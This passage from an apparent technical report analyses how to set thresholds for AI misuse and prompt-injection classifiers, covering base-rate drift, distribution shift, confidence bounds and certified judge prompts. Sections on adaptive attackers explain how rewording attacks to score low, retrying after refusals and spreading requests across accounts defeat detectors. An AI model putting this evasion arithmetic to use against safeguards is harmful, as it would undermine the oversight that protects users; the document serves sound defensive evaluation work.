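Since the base rate will remain uncertain, it helps to see how each threshold would perform across a range of possible values. Cárdenas and Baras (2006), in *Evaluation of Classifiers*, designed the B-ROC curve (B for Bayesian) for this purpose. It keeps TPR on the vertical axis but replaces FPR with the share of alarms that are false (one minus precision). A classifier has one curve for each base rate, and Cárdenas and Baras draw them for base rates from 1 in 10 down to 1 in 10 million.

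They argue that people have no feel for very small false positive rates. Few could say whether an FPR of 0.001 is much better than one of 0.005, but anyone who has to answer alarms understands what it means for nine in ten to be false. For the running example, the points on three of the curves are:

| Threshold | TPR | False share of flags at 1 in 1,000 | At 1 in 10,000 | At 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
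| T1 | 0.50 | 29% | 80% | 97.6% |
| T3 | 0.80 | 56% | 93% | 99.2% |
| T4 | 0.88 | 85% | 98.3% | 99.8% |
| T5 | 0.95 | 95.5% | 99.5% | 99.95% |

A provider that wants at least one in ten flags to be correct could see that T3 meets this goal if 1 in 1,000 exchanges is harmful, but not if 1 in 10,000 is. An ordinary ROC plot doesn't show this difference.

B-ROC curves are less helpful when misuse is extremely rare. At a base rate of 1 in 100,000, all four points crowd against the right-hand edge, and the number of false alarms per real case (125 at T3) is easier to read. The curves also leave out costs, and lines of equal cost are not parallel on them as they are on the ROC plot. A team should therefore choose its threshold on the ROC plot and use the B-ROC curve to explain the consequences to whoever staffs the review team.

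### Drift, campaigns and differences between products

When the base rate changes, a team can recalculate the slope and move to another vertex of the hull, as Provost and Fawcett intended. Whether this works depends on how fast the base rate changes and how soon the team finds out.

Slow drift in the base rate is easy to track, but misuse rates can also change quickly. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, the rates that Williams and colleagues measured changed by a factor of 1.5 or more in 11 of 20 categories. Extremist content changed most, rising from 0.8 to 4.6 per 100,000 replies. Rates under a single model often varied more from week to week than they changed between models, although updates to the models' instructions may explain some of that variation.

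Most changes of this size would not lead the invented provider to choose a different threshold. With R at 1,000, misuse would have to rise fivefold or fall almost fourfold before another vertex did better than T3. Reviewers reading 5,000 flags a day would confirm about 280 harmful exchanges a week, so the provider would notice a shift that large well before a monthly review.

A sudden campaign can end before the review happens. Activity that Anthropic attributed to people linked to Alibaba ran from April 22 to June 5, 2026, and averaged about 640,000 conversations a day. Fortune (2026) reports that an earlier set of campaigns, which Anthropic attributed to three other Chinese companies, involved over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 accounts.

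Suppose a campaign raises the invented provider's misuse to 10,000 harmful exchanges a day for ten days. Losses are then about 2 million units a day at T3 and about 700,000 at T5. Staying at T3 for the ten days adds 13 million units of loss, more than T3's total in an ordinary year. A surge this large is easy to detect because it raises T3's daily flags from about 10,000 to about 18,000. The provider needs an automatic alarm on the flag rate and a plan for responding the same day. If the campaign comes from linked accounts, the provider should ban them or lower the threshold only for them, so that other users are not subject to T5.

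Products with different base rates call for separate thresholds from the start. Suppose 9 million of the provider's daily exchanges come from its chat app and 1 million from its developer interface, with 10 harmful exchanges in the app and 90 in the interface. The base rates are 1 in 900,000 and about 1 in 11,000. If the classifier works equally well on both, T1 is best for the app and T4 for the interface. The total loss is then 22,600 units a day, compared with 30,000 for T3 on both. A provider that tracked only its overall base rate would miss this difference between products, because the overall rate is 1 in 100,000 however the 100 harmful exchanges are split between them.

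### The case for ignoring the base rate

A provider with a false positive budget can set its threshold without a base rate, and a provider that minimises expected cost needs the base rate less than the formula suggests. To choose between T3 and T4, the provider only has to know whether the extra exchanges T4 would flag are worth flagging. If R is 1,000, they are worth flagging when more than about 1 in 1,000 of them is harmful.

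Reviewers can check this by reading exchanges that score between T3 and T4. If they read 3,000 and find no misuse, the provider can be 95% confident that misuse makes up less than 1 in 1,000 of these exchanges and that it should stay at T3. Between T1 and T3, they would find about 11 harmful exchanges in 3,000, confirming that the move from T1 down to T3 was right. Neither check requires the base rate, the TPR or the FPR. Each band of scores should run from one vertex of the hull to the next, because where the ROC curve dips below the hull, a narrower band can contain a smaller share of misuse than the exchanges scoring just below it.

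This is probably the best argument for not estimating the base rate, and it holds for misuse that reviewers can recognise and that occurs often enough to count. A provider still needs the base rate to judge how much harm its safeguards let through and whether a better classifier would be worth the money. The provider also has to repeat the check after changing the threshold, since attackers may respond.

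The check becomes impractical for the worst kinds of misuse. With R at 100,000, the provider should flag anything with a probability of harm above about 1 in 100,000. To be confident that a band of scores falls below that level, reviewers would have to read about 300,000 exchanges without finding any misuse, which would take 10,000 hours. They would also have to recognise a disguised step towards a weapon. When misuse is this rare and serious, a provider can learn little from its own traffic about how often it happens, and has to rely on outside estimates of how many people are likely to try.

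## Whether the measured ROC curve holds in deployment

When the base rate changes, a provider that minimises expected cost recalculates the iso-performance slope and moves to another vertex of the same hull. This works only if the hull has not changed. A team usually measures its ROC curve on known jailbreaks and a collection of harmless prompts, but then runs the classifier on real users' prompts and on attacks written after the test.

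### The stability assumption

Under a new base rate, every threshold keeps its operating point only if two things stay the same:

- for any score, the share of harmful items that reach it
- for any score, the share of legitimate items that reach it.

The measured ROC curve holds in deployment even if the amounts of misuse and benign traffic change, as long as the make-up of each group stays the same. This follows from the definitions of TPR and FPR, as van Amsterdam (2024) shows for medical predictions in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*.

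In the running example, suppose 80 of the 100 daily harmful exchanges are jailbreaks copied from public forums, and 20 are requests that a skilled person has disguised as ordinary work. T3 catches 92% of the copied ones and 32% of the disguised ones, so its TPR is 80%. If the disguised requests rise to 100 a day while the copied ones stay at 80, T3 catches about 106 of the 180, and its TPR falls to 59% even though neither the classifier nor either kind of attack has changed. A provider that noticed the rise in misuse but still assumed a TPR of 80% would expect 36 misses a day, when the true number is about 74.

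### The dispute over when the assumption is reasonable

Webb and Ting (2005), in *On the Application of ROC Analysis to Predict Classification Performance*, urged caution about using ROC curves to predict performance under a new base rate. They described two situations in which the prediction is likely to fail. In one, a class contains subclasses that can grow at different rates, such as copied and disguised attacks. In the other, the attributes the classifier uses help cause the class.

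Their example of the second situation, which Fawcett and Flach (2005) retell in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, is a golfer who plays only when the weather is pleasant and he is free. Suppose he is free half the time, half of all days are pleasant, and a classifier predicts golf on every pleasant day. He plays on a quarter of days, and the classifier's FPR is 1/3. In a summer when 80% of days are pleasant, he plays on 40% of days and the FPR doubles to 2/3, because a larger share of the days without golf are pleasant.

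Fawcett and Flach accept this but reply that in many domains the class causes the attributes. For example, an infection causes fever and coughing. If an epidemic doubles the number of infected people, each should still have the same symptoms, unless the organism mutates. Likewise, an ageing heating element in a factory produces more badly coated fluorescent tubes, but the defect looks the same on each one. In such cases, the base rate can change without affecting TPR or FPR.

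They also give an example that complicates their argument. In mobile phone fraud, the class again causes the behaviour, but fraudsters and honest customers each include several kinds of people. TPR and FPR can change if the mix within either class changes.

Misuse screening looks much more like phone fraud than like an infection. A person's intention shapes what they type, which fits the pattern Fawcett and Flach defend. But people who misuse AI range from bored teenagers to professional criminals, and their numbers don't rise and fall together. Some definitions of misuse also resemble the golf example. If a provider counts a request as harmful when it names a certain pathogen and asks how to grow it, an outbreak in the news could lead more people of every kind to name the pathogen, raising both the base rate and the FPR.

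Later medical evidence partly supports Fawcett and Flach. Van Amsterdam measured how much the area under the ROC curve changed when researchers tested published heart disease models on new patients. The variance of the relative change was about eight times as large for models that predict a future event from risk factors as for models that diagnose an existing condition. However, only 16 of the 1,170 tests involved diagnostic models. Van Amsterdam also notes that, according to systematic reviews, the error rates of diagnostic models vary with how common the disease is.

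### When real users score higher than test prompts

Legitimate prompts can score differently in deployment than in calibration. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) tested jailbreak detectors that read a model's internal activity, with thresholds set to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of harmless instructions. On prompts from real users, the detectors flagged more than 5% in 19 of 20 combinations of detector and model, because real prompts tended to score higher. The calibration set had only 200 prompts, so some error was likely by chance. But for one detector, calibrating on the same number of prompts from ToxicChat, a collection of real users' prompts, led to fewer false positives, so most of the problem came from the kind of prompt. The shift can also go the other way. Anthropic's classifiers refused a smaller share of production traffic than their calibration rate.

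A provider can spot this kind of error quickly from its flag rate and raise its threshold. This restores the FPR but may leave very little TPR. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) gives an example in which a prompt injection detector from the company ProtectAI had to keep its FPR at 1% on the kind of documents that an agent reads. Harmless documents scored so high that the threshold had to be 1.0, the maximum. At that threshold, the detector missed 98.3% of the attacks in one test set and 99.3% in another. No other threshold would have caught more attacks within the 1% limit, so the problem was the detector's ROC curve on those documents.

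### Prompt injection detectors on unfamiliar data

Akinrele and Gowda (2026), in *Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent*, measured how far such curves move. They trained a range of detectors on 694 prompts from three public collections: AdvBench, JailbreakBench and a set from the company deepset. They tested the detectors on other prompts from the same collections and on three unfamiliar sets, each half attacks and half harmless prompts:

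- **Broad:** 768 prompts, with harmful requests from the HarmBench benchmark and ordinary instructions from the Alpaca dataset.
- **Hard negatives:** 678 prompts, with prompt injections and harmless prompts that contain typical attack wording.
- **Standard injection:** 3,986 prompts from a benchmark by Qualifire, whose harmless prompts do not deliberately imitate attacks.

Each cell below gives the TPR at an FPR of 1%, then at 5%, averaged over three random splits of the training collections:

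| Detector | Familiar collections | Broad | Hard negatives | Standard injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word frequencies | 28%, 62% | 11%, 28% | 23%, 54% | 4%, 15% |
| Word frequencies and warning phrases | 28%, 64% | 11%, 27% | 1%, 5% | 1%, 8% |
| Sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of meaning) | 51%, 71% | 19%, 41% | 1%, 10% | 6%, 24% |
| RoBERTa (a small language model) | 55%, 96% | 44%, 58% | 11%, 35% | 10%, 31% |
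| DeBERTa (another small language model) | 74%, 94% | 34%, 52% | 35%, 60% | 10%, 29% |
| RoBERTa and hand-written rules | 56%, 96% | 46%, 59% | 28%, 44% | 12%, 31% |

Akinrele and Gowda also tested LLM Guard, a ready-made scanner built on what appears to be the same ProtectAI detector. At an FPR of 5%, it caught 33% of attacks in the standard set, the highest share of any detector, along with 27% in the familiar collections, 21% in the broad set and 0.3% among the hard negatives. At an FPR of 1%, LLM Guard was again the best on the standard set, while DeBERTa did best on the familiar collections and the hard negatives, and RoBERTa with rules did best on the broad set.

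These changes can alter which classifier a provider chooses using the hull. On the familiar collections, RoBERTa performs much better than the word-frequency detector at both limits, so the provider would probably discard the word-frequency detector. On the hard negatives, however, the word-frequency detector catches more attacks than RoBERTa at both limits. Adding a few warning phrases to the word-frequency detector, such as references to system prompts, made almost no difference on familiar data but cut its TPR on the hard negatives from 54% to 5%.

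Some of the rankings are uncertain. The familiar test set had only 40 harmless prompts, so a 1% limit on false positives allowed none, and DeBERTa's 60% on the hard negatives had a standard deviation of 37 percentage points across the three splits. The drop from familiar data to the standard injection set is much more convincing, because it is large for every detector trained in the study.

Poor calibration seems unlikely to explain much of the weakness at low FPRs in the table, although Akinrele and Gowda suspect it does. They read each TPR off the test set's own ROC curve, and recalibrating the scores doesn't change their order, so it can't change the curve (except where it creates ties). The detectors had trouble ranking unfamiliar attacks above unfamiliar harmless prompts.

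In *From Detection to Decision*, Lan, Kaul and colleagues (2026) found similar weaknesses in off-the-shelf detectors. They tested two sizes of Llama Prompt Guard 2, GPT-5.5 acting as a judge, and Jev, a commercial model that answers a developer's question with a probability. On 47,611 examples, the four detectors caught between 0.9% and 12.5% of attacks at an FPR of 1%. Recalibrating Prompt Guard made its probabilities more accurate but recovered none of the attacks it had missed at a threshold of 0.5. About 86% of the attacks came from one benchmark, BIPIA, so the overall figures mostly describe that kind of attack. A different mix of attacks could give the same detectors a very different curve.

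### One threshold, two sets of harmful prompts

A team that tests on only one set of harmful prompts can misjudge how much its threshold matters. In *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026) put Jev in front of a small language model and varied the score at which it blocked a prompt. They used 520 harmful prompts from AdvBench, 200 unsafe prompts from the XSTest benchmark, and 250 safe XSTest prompts that sound dangerous, such as "What is suicide?"

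The model answered almost no AdvBench prompts over a wide range of thresholds, but it answered substantially more of the unsafe XSTest prompts as the threshold rose. This is because Jev scored the AdvBench prompts higher. They averaged 0.98, so a threshold almost anywhere below that would block most of them. The unsafe XSTest prompts averaged 0.87, and the safe ones 0.14.

| | Threshold of 0.50 | Threshold of 0.765 |
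|---|---|---|
| AdvBench prompts answered | 0.4% | 0.8% |
| Unsafe XSTest prompts answered | 7.5% | 14.5% |
| Safe XSTest prompts refused | 10.8% | 4.0% |

(The 0.8% follows from the published totals.)

The two sets lead to very different conclusions about whether to lower the threshold. Moving it from 0.765 to 0.50 refuses another 6.8% of safe prompts and stops another 7% of the unsafe XSTest prompts, but only about another 0.4% of the AdvBench ones. If 1 prompt in 100 were harmful, the lower threshold would be worthwhile at an R above about 96 for attacks like those in XSTest, and only above about 1,750 for attacks like those in AdvBench. The second figure is very rough because it depends on just two AdvBench prompts, but a team that tested only on AdvBench would see little reason to use the lower threshold.

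These rates describe the filter and the model together, since the model refused a few prompts itself. Some answers to harmful prompts were also safe, including 6 of the 40 from the unfiltered model that one team member read.

### What attackers do to the curve

People who want a harmful answer look for wording that the classifier scores low. They keep the wording that works and often share it, so the scores of harmful items fall over time while those of legitimate items barely change. The operating points move straight down on the ROC plot, so TPR measured on past attacks overstates TPR on future ones. Akinrele and Gowda cite research finding that many existing detectors are ineffective against attackers who adapt to them.

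Whether a provider should respond to reworded attacks by lowering its threshold depends on how those attacks score. Suppose 80% of the invented provider's attackers disguise their requests well enough to score like ordinary traffic. T3's TPR falls to 16% and T1's to 10%. With R at 1,000, T3's cost is about 94,000 units a day and T1's is about 92,000, so the provider should raise its threshold to T1. Lowering the threshold would mostly flag more legitimate users, because the disguised attacks are spread thinly among them.

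Suppose attackers reword their requests so that half of the attacks T3 used to catch score just below it, while T4 still catches them. T3 then costs 70,000 units a day and T4 costs 62,000, so the provider should lower its threshold to T4. Attackers may then reword their requests to score below T4 as well, a problem that equilibrium strategies are meant to address.

To tell these two situations apart, the provider needs the score of every attack that gets through, whether a red team finds it or it is discovered later. Without the scores, a list of successful attacks shows that TPR has fallen but does little to show which way to move the threshold.

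### Ten attempts and a thousand exchanges

TPR and FPR also look quite different when someone uses the system many times. If each exchange is independent of the others:

**chance that at least one of n attacks passes = 1 − TPRⁿ**

**chance of at least one false positive in m legitimate exchanges = 1 − (1 − FPR)ᵐ**

At T3, an attacker has a 20% chance of getting a single request through and an 89% chance of getting at least one of ten through. A legitimate user has a 0.1% chance of being flagged on one exchange and a 63% chance of being flagged at least once in 1,000 exchanges. The rates for a single exchange can therefore make a threshold look stricter on attackers and gentler on users than it is over a few months of use.

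Real attempts are rarely independent. If an attacker sends the same prompt ten times to a classifier that scores only prompts, he gets the same result each time, so his chance of getting through stays at 20%. If T3 catches 90% of attempts by three-quarters of attackers and 50% of attempts by the rest, the average TPR is still 80%, but the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes is 74%. An attacker who learns from each refusal can exceed the 89% chance that ten independent attempts would give him. If his chance of being caught starts at 80% and falls by five percentage points after each attempt, his chance of at least one success in ten is 99.7%.

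False positives also cluster. If all of T3's false positives fall on the 1% of users who are chemists, only 1% of people who send 1,000 exchanges are ever flagged, instead of 63%, but each of those chemists is flagged about 100 times.

Banning accounts changes the picture again. If errors are independent and the provider bans an account after a fixed number of flags, T3 has these results:

| Flags before a ban | Legitimate users banned within 1,000 exchanges | Attackers who get at least one answer before a ban |
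|---|---|---|
| 1 | 63% | 20% |
| 2 | 26% | 36% |
| 3 | 8% | 49% |
| 5 | 0.4% | 67% |

Under the five-flag rule, an attacker who keeps going until he is banned gets an average of 1.25 answers from each account. Someone who needs 20 answers for a long project would use up about 16 accounts, which could be a serious obstacle if new accounts are hard to get. Someone who needs only one answer will probably get it from the first account. The rule is therefore much better at stopping long projects than at stopping single dangerous questions.

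The figure of 0.4% for legitimate users also assumes that errors on separate exchanges are independent. The five-flag rule would ban almost every chemist in the earlier example, because five flags on the same topic may all come from one mistake by the classifier. A provider should therefore measure a ban rule's error rates on whole accounts rather than calculate them from the rates for single exchanges. It can plot several ban rules as operating points and take their hull, as long as it also restates the base rate and R per account. R may be much lower for bans than for refusals.

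### Keeping several hulls

Fawcett and Flach ask critics of the stability assumption what people should do instead, since nobody will abandon a method without a better alternative. For misuse screening, a reasonable answer is to keep a separate hull for each kind of attack, remeasure them regularly, and choose a threshold that is acceptable on all of them.

For the invented provider, the copied and disguised attacks might have the following rates. With 80 copied and 20 disguised attacks a day, they average out to the TPRs used throughout. The costs assume an R of 1,000 and 100 attacks a day, all of one kind:

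| Threshold | TPR on copied attacks | TPR on disguised attacks | Daily cost if all are copied | Daily cost if all are disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | 60% | 10% | 42,000 | 92,000 |
| T3 | 92% | 32% | 18,000 | 78,000 |
| T4 | 96% | 56% | 54,000 | 94,000 |
| T5 | 98% | 83% | 202,000 | 217,000 |

T3 is the best threshold in both cases, even though it misses more than eight times as many disguised attacks as copied ones. The best threshold changes only if the slopes of the curve change enough, so a classifier can become much less effective while its best threshold stays the same.

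The separate hulls also narrow the range of R over which T3 is the best threshold. On the combined hull, it was best for any R between 267 and 5,000, but it is best on both separate hulls only for an R between about 364 and 1,667. At an R of 3,000, T3 would cost 32,000 units a day more than T4 if all the attacks were disguised, and T4 would cost 28,000 more than T3 if they were all copied. Either threshold might be acceptable, but T1 and T5 would not be, because each would cost at least 69,000 more than the best threshold against either kind of attack.

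To test a threshold on attacks it hasn't seen, a team can choose the threshold using all its datasets except one, check the result on the one left out, and repeat this for each dataset. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) tests malicious-prompt classifiers in a similar way, leaving out one dataset at a time from a collection of 17 with about 105,000 prompts in total. Only 6 of the 17 contain both malicious and harmless prompts, so a team using this collection could check only TPR or only FPR on each of the other 11.

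The datasets also have to differ from one another. Van Amsterdam points out that if a model has the same error rates and the same calibration in two settings, the settings are probably too similar to test it. Ten collections of jailbreaks copied from the same forum would give a team ten nearly identical hulls and false confidence that the curve will hold in deployment.

The provider can repeat the measurements on legitimate traffic at little cost, but to repeat them on attacks, it has to pay people to find new ones. It should do this at least whenever it retrains the classifier or learns of a new jailbreak. It will still have no hull for attack methods that nobody working for it has thought of.

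Sometimes no threshold is acceptable on every hull. Lan and colleagues sent each detector's uncertain inputs to a GPT-5.5 reviewer and looked for the point at which the whole system missed at most 1% of attacks. With every detector, they had to send the reviewer more than 91.8% of inputs to reach that point, and the system still blocked 41% to 46% of harmless ones. Some of this blocking occurred because they had set the reviewer to miss as few attacks as possible. A provider in this position needs a better classifier, or limits on what a hijacked agent can do, before the choice of threshold will make much difference.

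## Whether the hull can be measured at very low false positive rates

Measuring a separate hull for each kind of attack takes a lot of test data, and when misuse is rare, even one hull is hard to measure near the best operating points. A low base rate makes the iso-performance lines steep, so the best vertices lie at the far left of the ROC plot. In the running example, T1, T2 and T3 all have false positive rates of 0.001 or less. On a test set of 1,000 legitimate exchanges, T3 would flag one on average and T1 would usually flag none.

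### How many test items a low rate needs

If a classifier flags none of n independent legitimate items, a team can be 95% confident that its FPR is no higher than:

**1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3 ÷ n**

Showing with 95% confidence that an FPR is below 0.1% takes 2,995 legitimate items without a single flag. Iyer (2015), in *Improving Biometric and Forensic Technology*, rounds this to 3,000 and calls the approximation the "rule of three". A classifier with a true FPR of 0.05% would pass this test only 22% of the time, so in practice a team needs a larger sample that allows for a few flags.

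Estimating the rate takes far more data, because the precision depends on the number of false positives in the sample. To estimate it to within 20% of the true rate with 95% confidence, a team needs about 96 false positives (Iyer's table gives 103). At an FPR of 0.05%, that requires about 190,000 legitimate items.

Public test sets are much smaller. Those in *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026), a study of prompt injection detection, include one with 339 harmless prompts and one with 116 prompts in total. The benign sets in *Passing the Test You Trained On* range from 339 to 7,504 items, and only the largest could support a claim of an FPR below 0.1%.

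A provider with its own traffic can measure very low false positive rates much more easily. The invented provider handles 190,000 exchanges in under half an hour, nearly all of them legitimate. Cunningham and colleagues also measured their final system's flag rate on production traffic.

Attacks are harder to collect than benign examples. A TPR of 0.80 measured on 100 attacks has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 ÷ 100), or 0.04. The 95% interval runs from about 0.72 to 0.88, which includes T4's TPR. Halving the standard error requires 400 attacks.

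All these figures assume that the test items are independent. *Biometric Testing Best Practices*, a 2002 guide, warns that ten samples from each of 100 people give less certainty than one from each of 1,000. If 100 test attacks are rewordings of ten jailbreaks, and the classifier treats all rewordings of a jailbreak alike, the standard error is 0.13 instead of 0.04. For legitimate traffic, a provider can avoid most of this problem by sampling one exchange per user.

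### Why a measured hull is too optimistic

Suppose T2's true operating point lay exactly on the line from T1 to T3, so that the true hull had no corner there. By chance, T2's measured point would fall above the line in about half of all test sets and below it in the other half. The procedure for building the hull keeps T2 as a false vertex when it falls above the line and deletes it when it falls below, so only the upward errors affect the hull. With 100 attacks and exactly known FPRs, the hull would be about 1 percentage point too high at T2's FPR on average. A real classifier has thousands of thresholds, which give this error many more chances to occur.

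If some attacks score above every legitimate item in the test set, the hull starts with a vertical edge, where the classifier catches attacks at a measured FPR of zero. The true FPR there can still be above zero. A new legitimate item has a 1 in 1,001 chance of scoring higher than all of 1,000 earlier ones, so a threshold just above the highest of those 1,000 scores has a true FPR of about 0.1% on average. For the invented provider, that is 10,000 false positives a day.

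The main remedy is to choose the vertex on one set of data and estimate its TPR and FPR on another. The estimate will still have sampling error, but the choice won't bias it. *Passing the Test You Trained On* picks its threshold for a 1% FPR on the same benign items it uses for evaluation, and acknowledges that this favours the detectors.

### Whether T2 is really below the hull

The hull excludes T2 because the slope from T2 to T3 (440) is steeper than the slope from T1 to T2 (267). The ratio of the two slopes is 1.65, and T2 is below the hull whenever the true ratio is above 1. An approximate 95% interval comes from multiplying and dividing the measured ratio by:

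**exp(1.96 × √(1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d))**

Here a and b are the numbers of test attacks that score between T1 and T2 and between T2 and T3, and c and d are the same counts for legitimate items. If every count comes out at its expected value, the results are:

| Test set | Attacks in the two bands | Legitimate items in the two bands | 95% interval for the ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 attacks, 10,000 legitimate items | 8 and 22 | 3 and 5 | 0.32 to 8.5 |
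| 100 attacks, 1 million legitimate items | 8 and 22 | 300 and 500 | 0.73 to 3.8 |
| 1,000 attacks, 10,000 legitimate items | 80 and 220 | 3 and 5 | 0.39 to 7.1 |
| 1,000 attacks, 1 million legitimate items | 80 and 220 | 300 and 500 | 1.2 to 2.2 |

Only the largest test set establishes that T2 is below the hull. With any of the others, T2 could be a genuine vertex.

The provider may not need to settle where T2 really lies. With R at 1,000, the iso-performance slope is 100. Even on the smallest test set, the 95% interval for the slope is about 170 to 1,160 from T2 to T3 and about 9 to 43 from T3 to T4. Because 100 is below the first interval and above the second, T3 is better than both of its neighbours. On the true hull, T3 beats T1 and T4 for any R between 267 and 5,000, but with this test set the provider can be confident of that only for R between about 580 and 2,300.

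A sensible rule is to test each vertex in the same way and merge those that the team cannot tell apart with its data. If the interval for the ratio of a vertex's two slopes includes 1, the team can drop the vertex and join its neighbours, unless the iso-performance slope is close to those two slopes. If it is close, the thresholds have similar expected costs, and the team can choose between them on other grounds, such as how many flags its reviewers can read.

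### Confidence bands

A team that wants error bars on the whole curve can use the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the test set, with replacement. Macskassy, Provost and Rosset, in *ROC Confidence Bands*, compared three ways of drawing a band meant to contain the whole true curve 90% of the time. They recommend fixed-width bands, which a team makes as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 bootstrap samples and plot an ROC curve for each.
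2. Measure how far each new curve strays from the original at its furthest point, along a fixed diagonal direction.
3. Find the distance that 90% of the curves stay within.
4. Shift the original curve by that distance up and to the left, then down and to the right, to get the edges of the band.

In simulations, these bands contained the true curve close to 90% of the time, except with very small samples and some weak classifiers. Joining separate intervals for each point gives a band that is too narrow, because the true curve can fall outside it at any point. Macskassy and Provost, in *Confidence Bands for ROC Curves*, had already found this problem with the intervals then common in machine learning.

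A band meant to contain the curve from a future test set has to be wider than one meant to contain the true curve, because both the old and the new curve differ from the true one. Macskassy and colleagues multiply the width by √2. On nine real datasets, the wider bands contained 85% to 87% of future curves on average. They left out a tenth dataset, the one with the most unequal classes, where the bands often contained none of the future curves. They tentatively attribute this to the small number of examples in the rarer class, a problem misuse teams usually have too.

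Fixed-width bands are also too wide at the ends of the curve. A band that extends 0.1 percentage points to either side would cover the whole region from T1 to T3. A provider with rare misuse will get more useful results from exact intervals at a few candidate thresholds, using a higher confidence level to allow for the number of thresholds. The bootstrap is unsuitable when the test set has no false positives, because every resample will have none either. It would estimate the FPR as exactly zero, although finding no false positives in 1,000 clean items is consistent with an FPR of 0.3%.

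### Harmful items in "legitimate" traffic

Live traffic gives a provider plenty of legitimate items, but some harmful ones come with them. If a share c of the supposedly legitimate sample is harmful, the measured rate is:

**measured FPR = (1 − c) × true FPR + c × TPR**

At the invented provider's base rate, harmful items mislabelled as benign hardly affect the measured FPR. But suppose 1 in 1,000 items in a public collection of conversations is harmful and mislabelled as benign. Counting correct flags on these items as false positives raises T1's measured FPR from 0.02% to 0.07%, T2's from 0.05% to 0.11%, and T3's from 0.1% to 0.18%. With a false positive budget of 0.1%, the provider would then use T1 instead of T3 and miss another 30 harmful exchanges a day.

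A provider minimising expected cost would be less affected. The mislabelled items shift every point to the right in proportion to its height, which flattens the slopes but doesn't change which points are vertices. The slope from T1 to T3 falls from 375 to 273, but this is still well above 100, so a provider with R at 1,000 would stay at T3.

*Asymmetric error control under imperfect supervision* (Yao, Rava and colleagues, 2021) studies this problem for classifiers with a cap on one type of error. In one simulated example, 15% of the items labeled as the class protected by the cap really belong to the other class. As a result, a threshold with a measured error rate of 5% has a true rate of only about 0.6%. For a misuse classifier, the example's score distributions imply that detection falls from 64% at a true error rate of 5% to 30% at this threshold.

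Their correction subtracts the part of the measured error that comes from wrong labels. It needs a deliberately low estimate of how many labels are wrong, because an overestimate would make the threshold too lenient. An unbiased estimate isn't safe enough, since it will often be too high.

Relabelling is simpler for a harm classifier because only the flagged items affect the measured FPR, so reviewers can ignore the rest. In a sample of 100,000 items with 1 harmful item in 1,000, T3 flags about 180, which a reviewer can read in six hours at two minutes each.

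Automatic filtering is quicker but riskier. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) calibrates on 10,000 user messages from WildChat after removing conversations marked as toxic. This filter probably removes some real misuse, but it may also remove harmless messages that a classifier would wrongly flag, which would make the measured FPR too low.

### A guarantee for a false positive cap

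Choosing the lowest threshold whose measured FPR meets the cap doesn't ensure that the true FPR meets it. *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) reports a simulation of 1,000 datasets with a 5% cap. The true FPR met the cap for only about half of the thresholds chosen this way, and cross-validation did no better.

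Their alternative uses order statistics, which are simply the scores in sorted order. The team scores n legitimate items that it did not use for training, sorts the scores from lowest to highest, and flags anything above the k-th. The chance that the true FPR exceeds a cap α is then at most:

**sum over j from k to n of (n choose j) × (1 − α)^j × α^(n − j)**

This is the chance that no more than n − k of the n items come from the highest-scoring share α of legitimate traffic. The team picks the smallest k for which it is below a tolerance δ, such as 5%. With a cap of 0.1% and δ at 5%, the rule gives:

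| Legitimate items held out | Most that the threshold may flag | Share of the sample |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | No threshold qualifies | – |
| 2,995 | 0 | 0% |
| 10,000 | 4 | 0.04% |
| 100,000 | 83 | 0.083% |

With a small sample, a provider has to use a stricter threshold and misses more misuse. T3 would almost never qualify under this cap, however large the sample, because its true FPR is exactly 0.1%. A provider that wants T3 has to set the cap slightly higher. With 100,000 items and a cap of 0.13%, T3 would qualify more than 80% of the time.

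*PVDetector* (2026) calibrates a prompt injection detector for an FPR of at most 1% using only 100 harmless queries. Guaranteeing that limit with 95% confidence takes at least 299 queries. If a team sets the lowest threshold that flags no more than one of the 100 queries, the true FPR will be above 1% about 74% of the time.

Tong and colleagues also adapt the ROC plot. Their NP-ROC bands show the guaranteed upper limit on the capped error on the horizontal axis, and a range for the detection rate at each limit. A team can therefore see how much detection it would lose under a firm cap before committing to it.

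### Certified prompts for a language-model judge

Some harm classifiers have no threshold to adjust. For example, a general-purpose language model told to answer "block" or "allow" may return no score, so the operator can change its error rates only by rewriting its instructions. Each version of the instructions gives one operating point, and a team can still plot several points and take their convex hull.

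*Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails* (Jawad, Landeau and colleagues, 2026) offers a finite-sample guarantee for this case. It defines risk as the share of attacks missed (1 − TPR) and utility as the share of legitimate items allowed (1 − FPR). The operator sets a limit on risk, and the method looks for the prompt with the highest utility within that limit. In the paper's experiments, the chance of certifying a prompt whose true risk exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

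The simpler method, CPS, uses an optimiser to write 20 prompts from training data. It calculates an upper confidence limit on each prompt's risk from separate certification data, using a stricter confidence level to account for the 20 attempts. Among the prompts whose upper limit is low enough, it picks the one that lets through the largest number of legitimate items. The other method, CRISP, rewrites prompts over 20 rounds based on the results. Reusing the same certification data would normally invalidate the guarantee, so CRISP limits how much information from that data reaches the search.

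The team tested both methods on two prompt injection datasets, one on leaks of system prompts and one on leaks of sensitive information. The certification sets contained between 140 and 903 attacks. Every certified prompt stayed within its risk limit on the test data. CPS found no certifiable prompt in 4 of 12 prompt injection settings, while CRISP found one in all 12.

With GPT-4o-mini as the judge on the BIPIA dataset, CRISP's results were:

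| Limit on missed attacks | Attacks missed in the test | Legitimate items blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 42% |
| 20% | 11% | 14% |
| 30% | 20% | 14% |

When the team repeated the experiment on 50 random splits of BIPIA, every certified prompt met its limit, usually by a large margin. The average miss rate was 9% under a 20% limit and 15% under a 30% limit. Small samples explain part of this margin. The smaller prompt injection dataset had 149 attacks for certification, so CPS could accept a prompt under a 10% limit only if the prompt missed at most five of them, or 3.4%.

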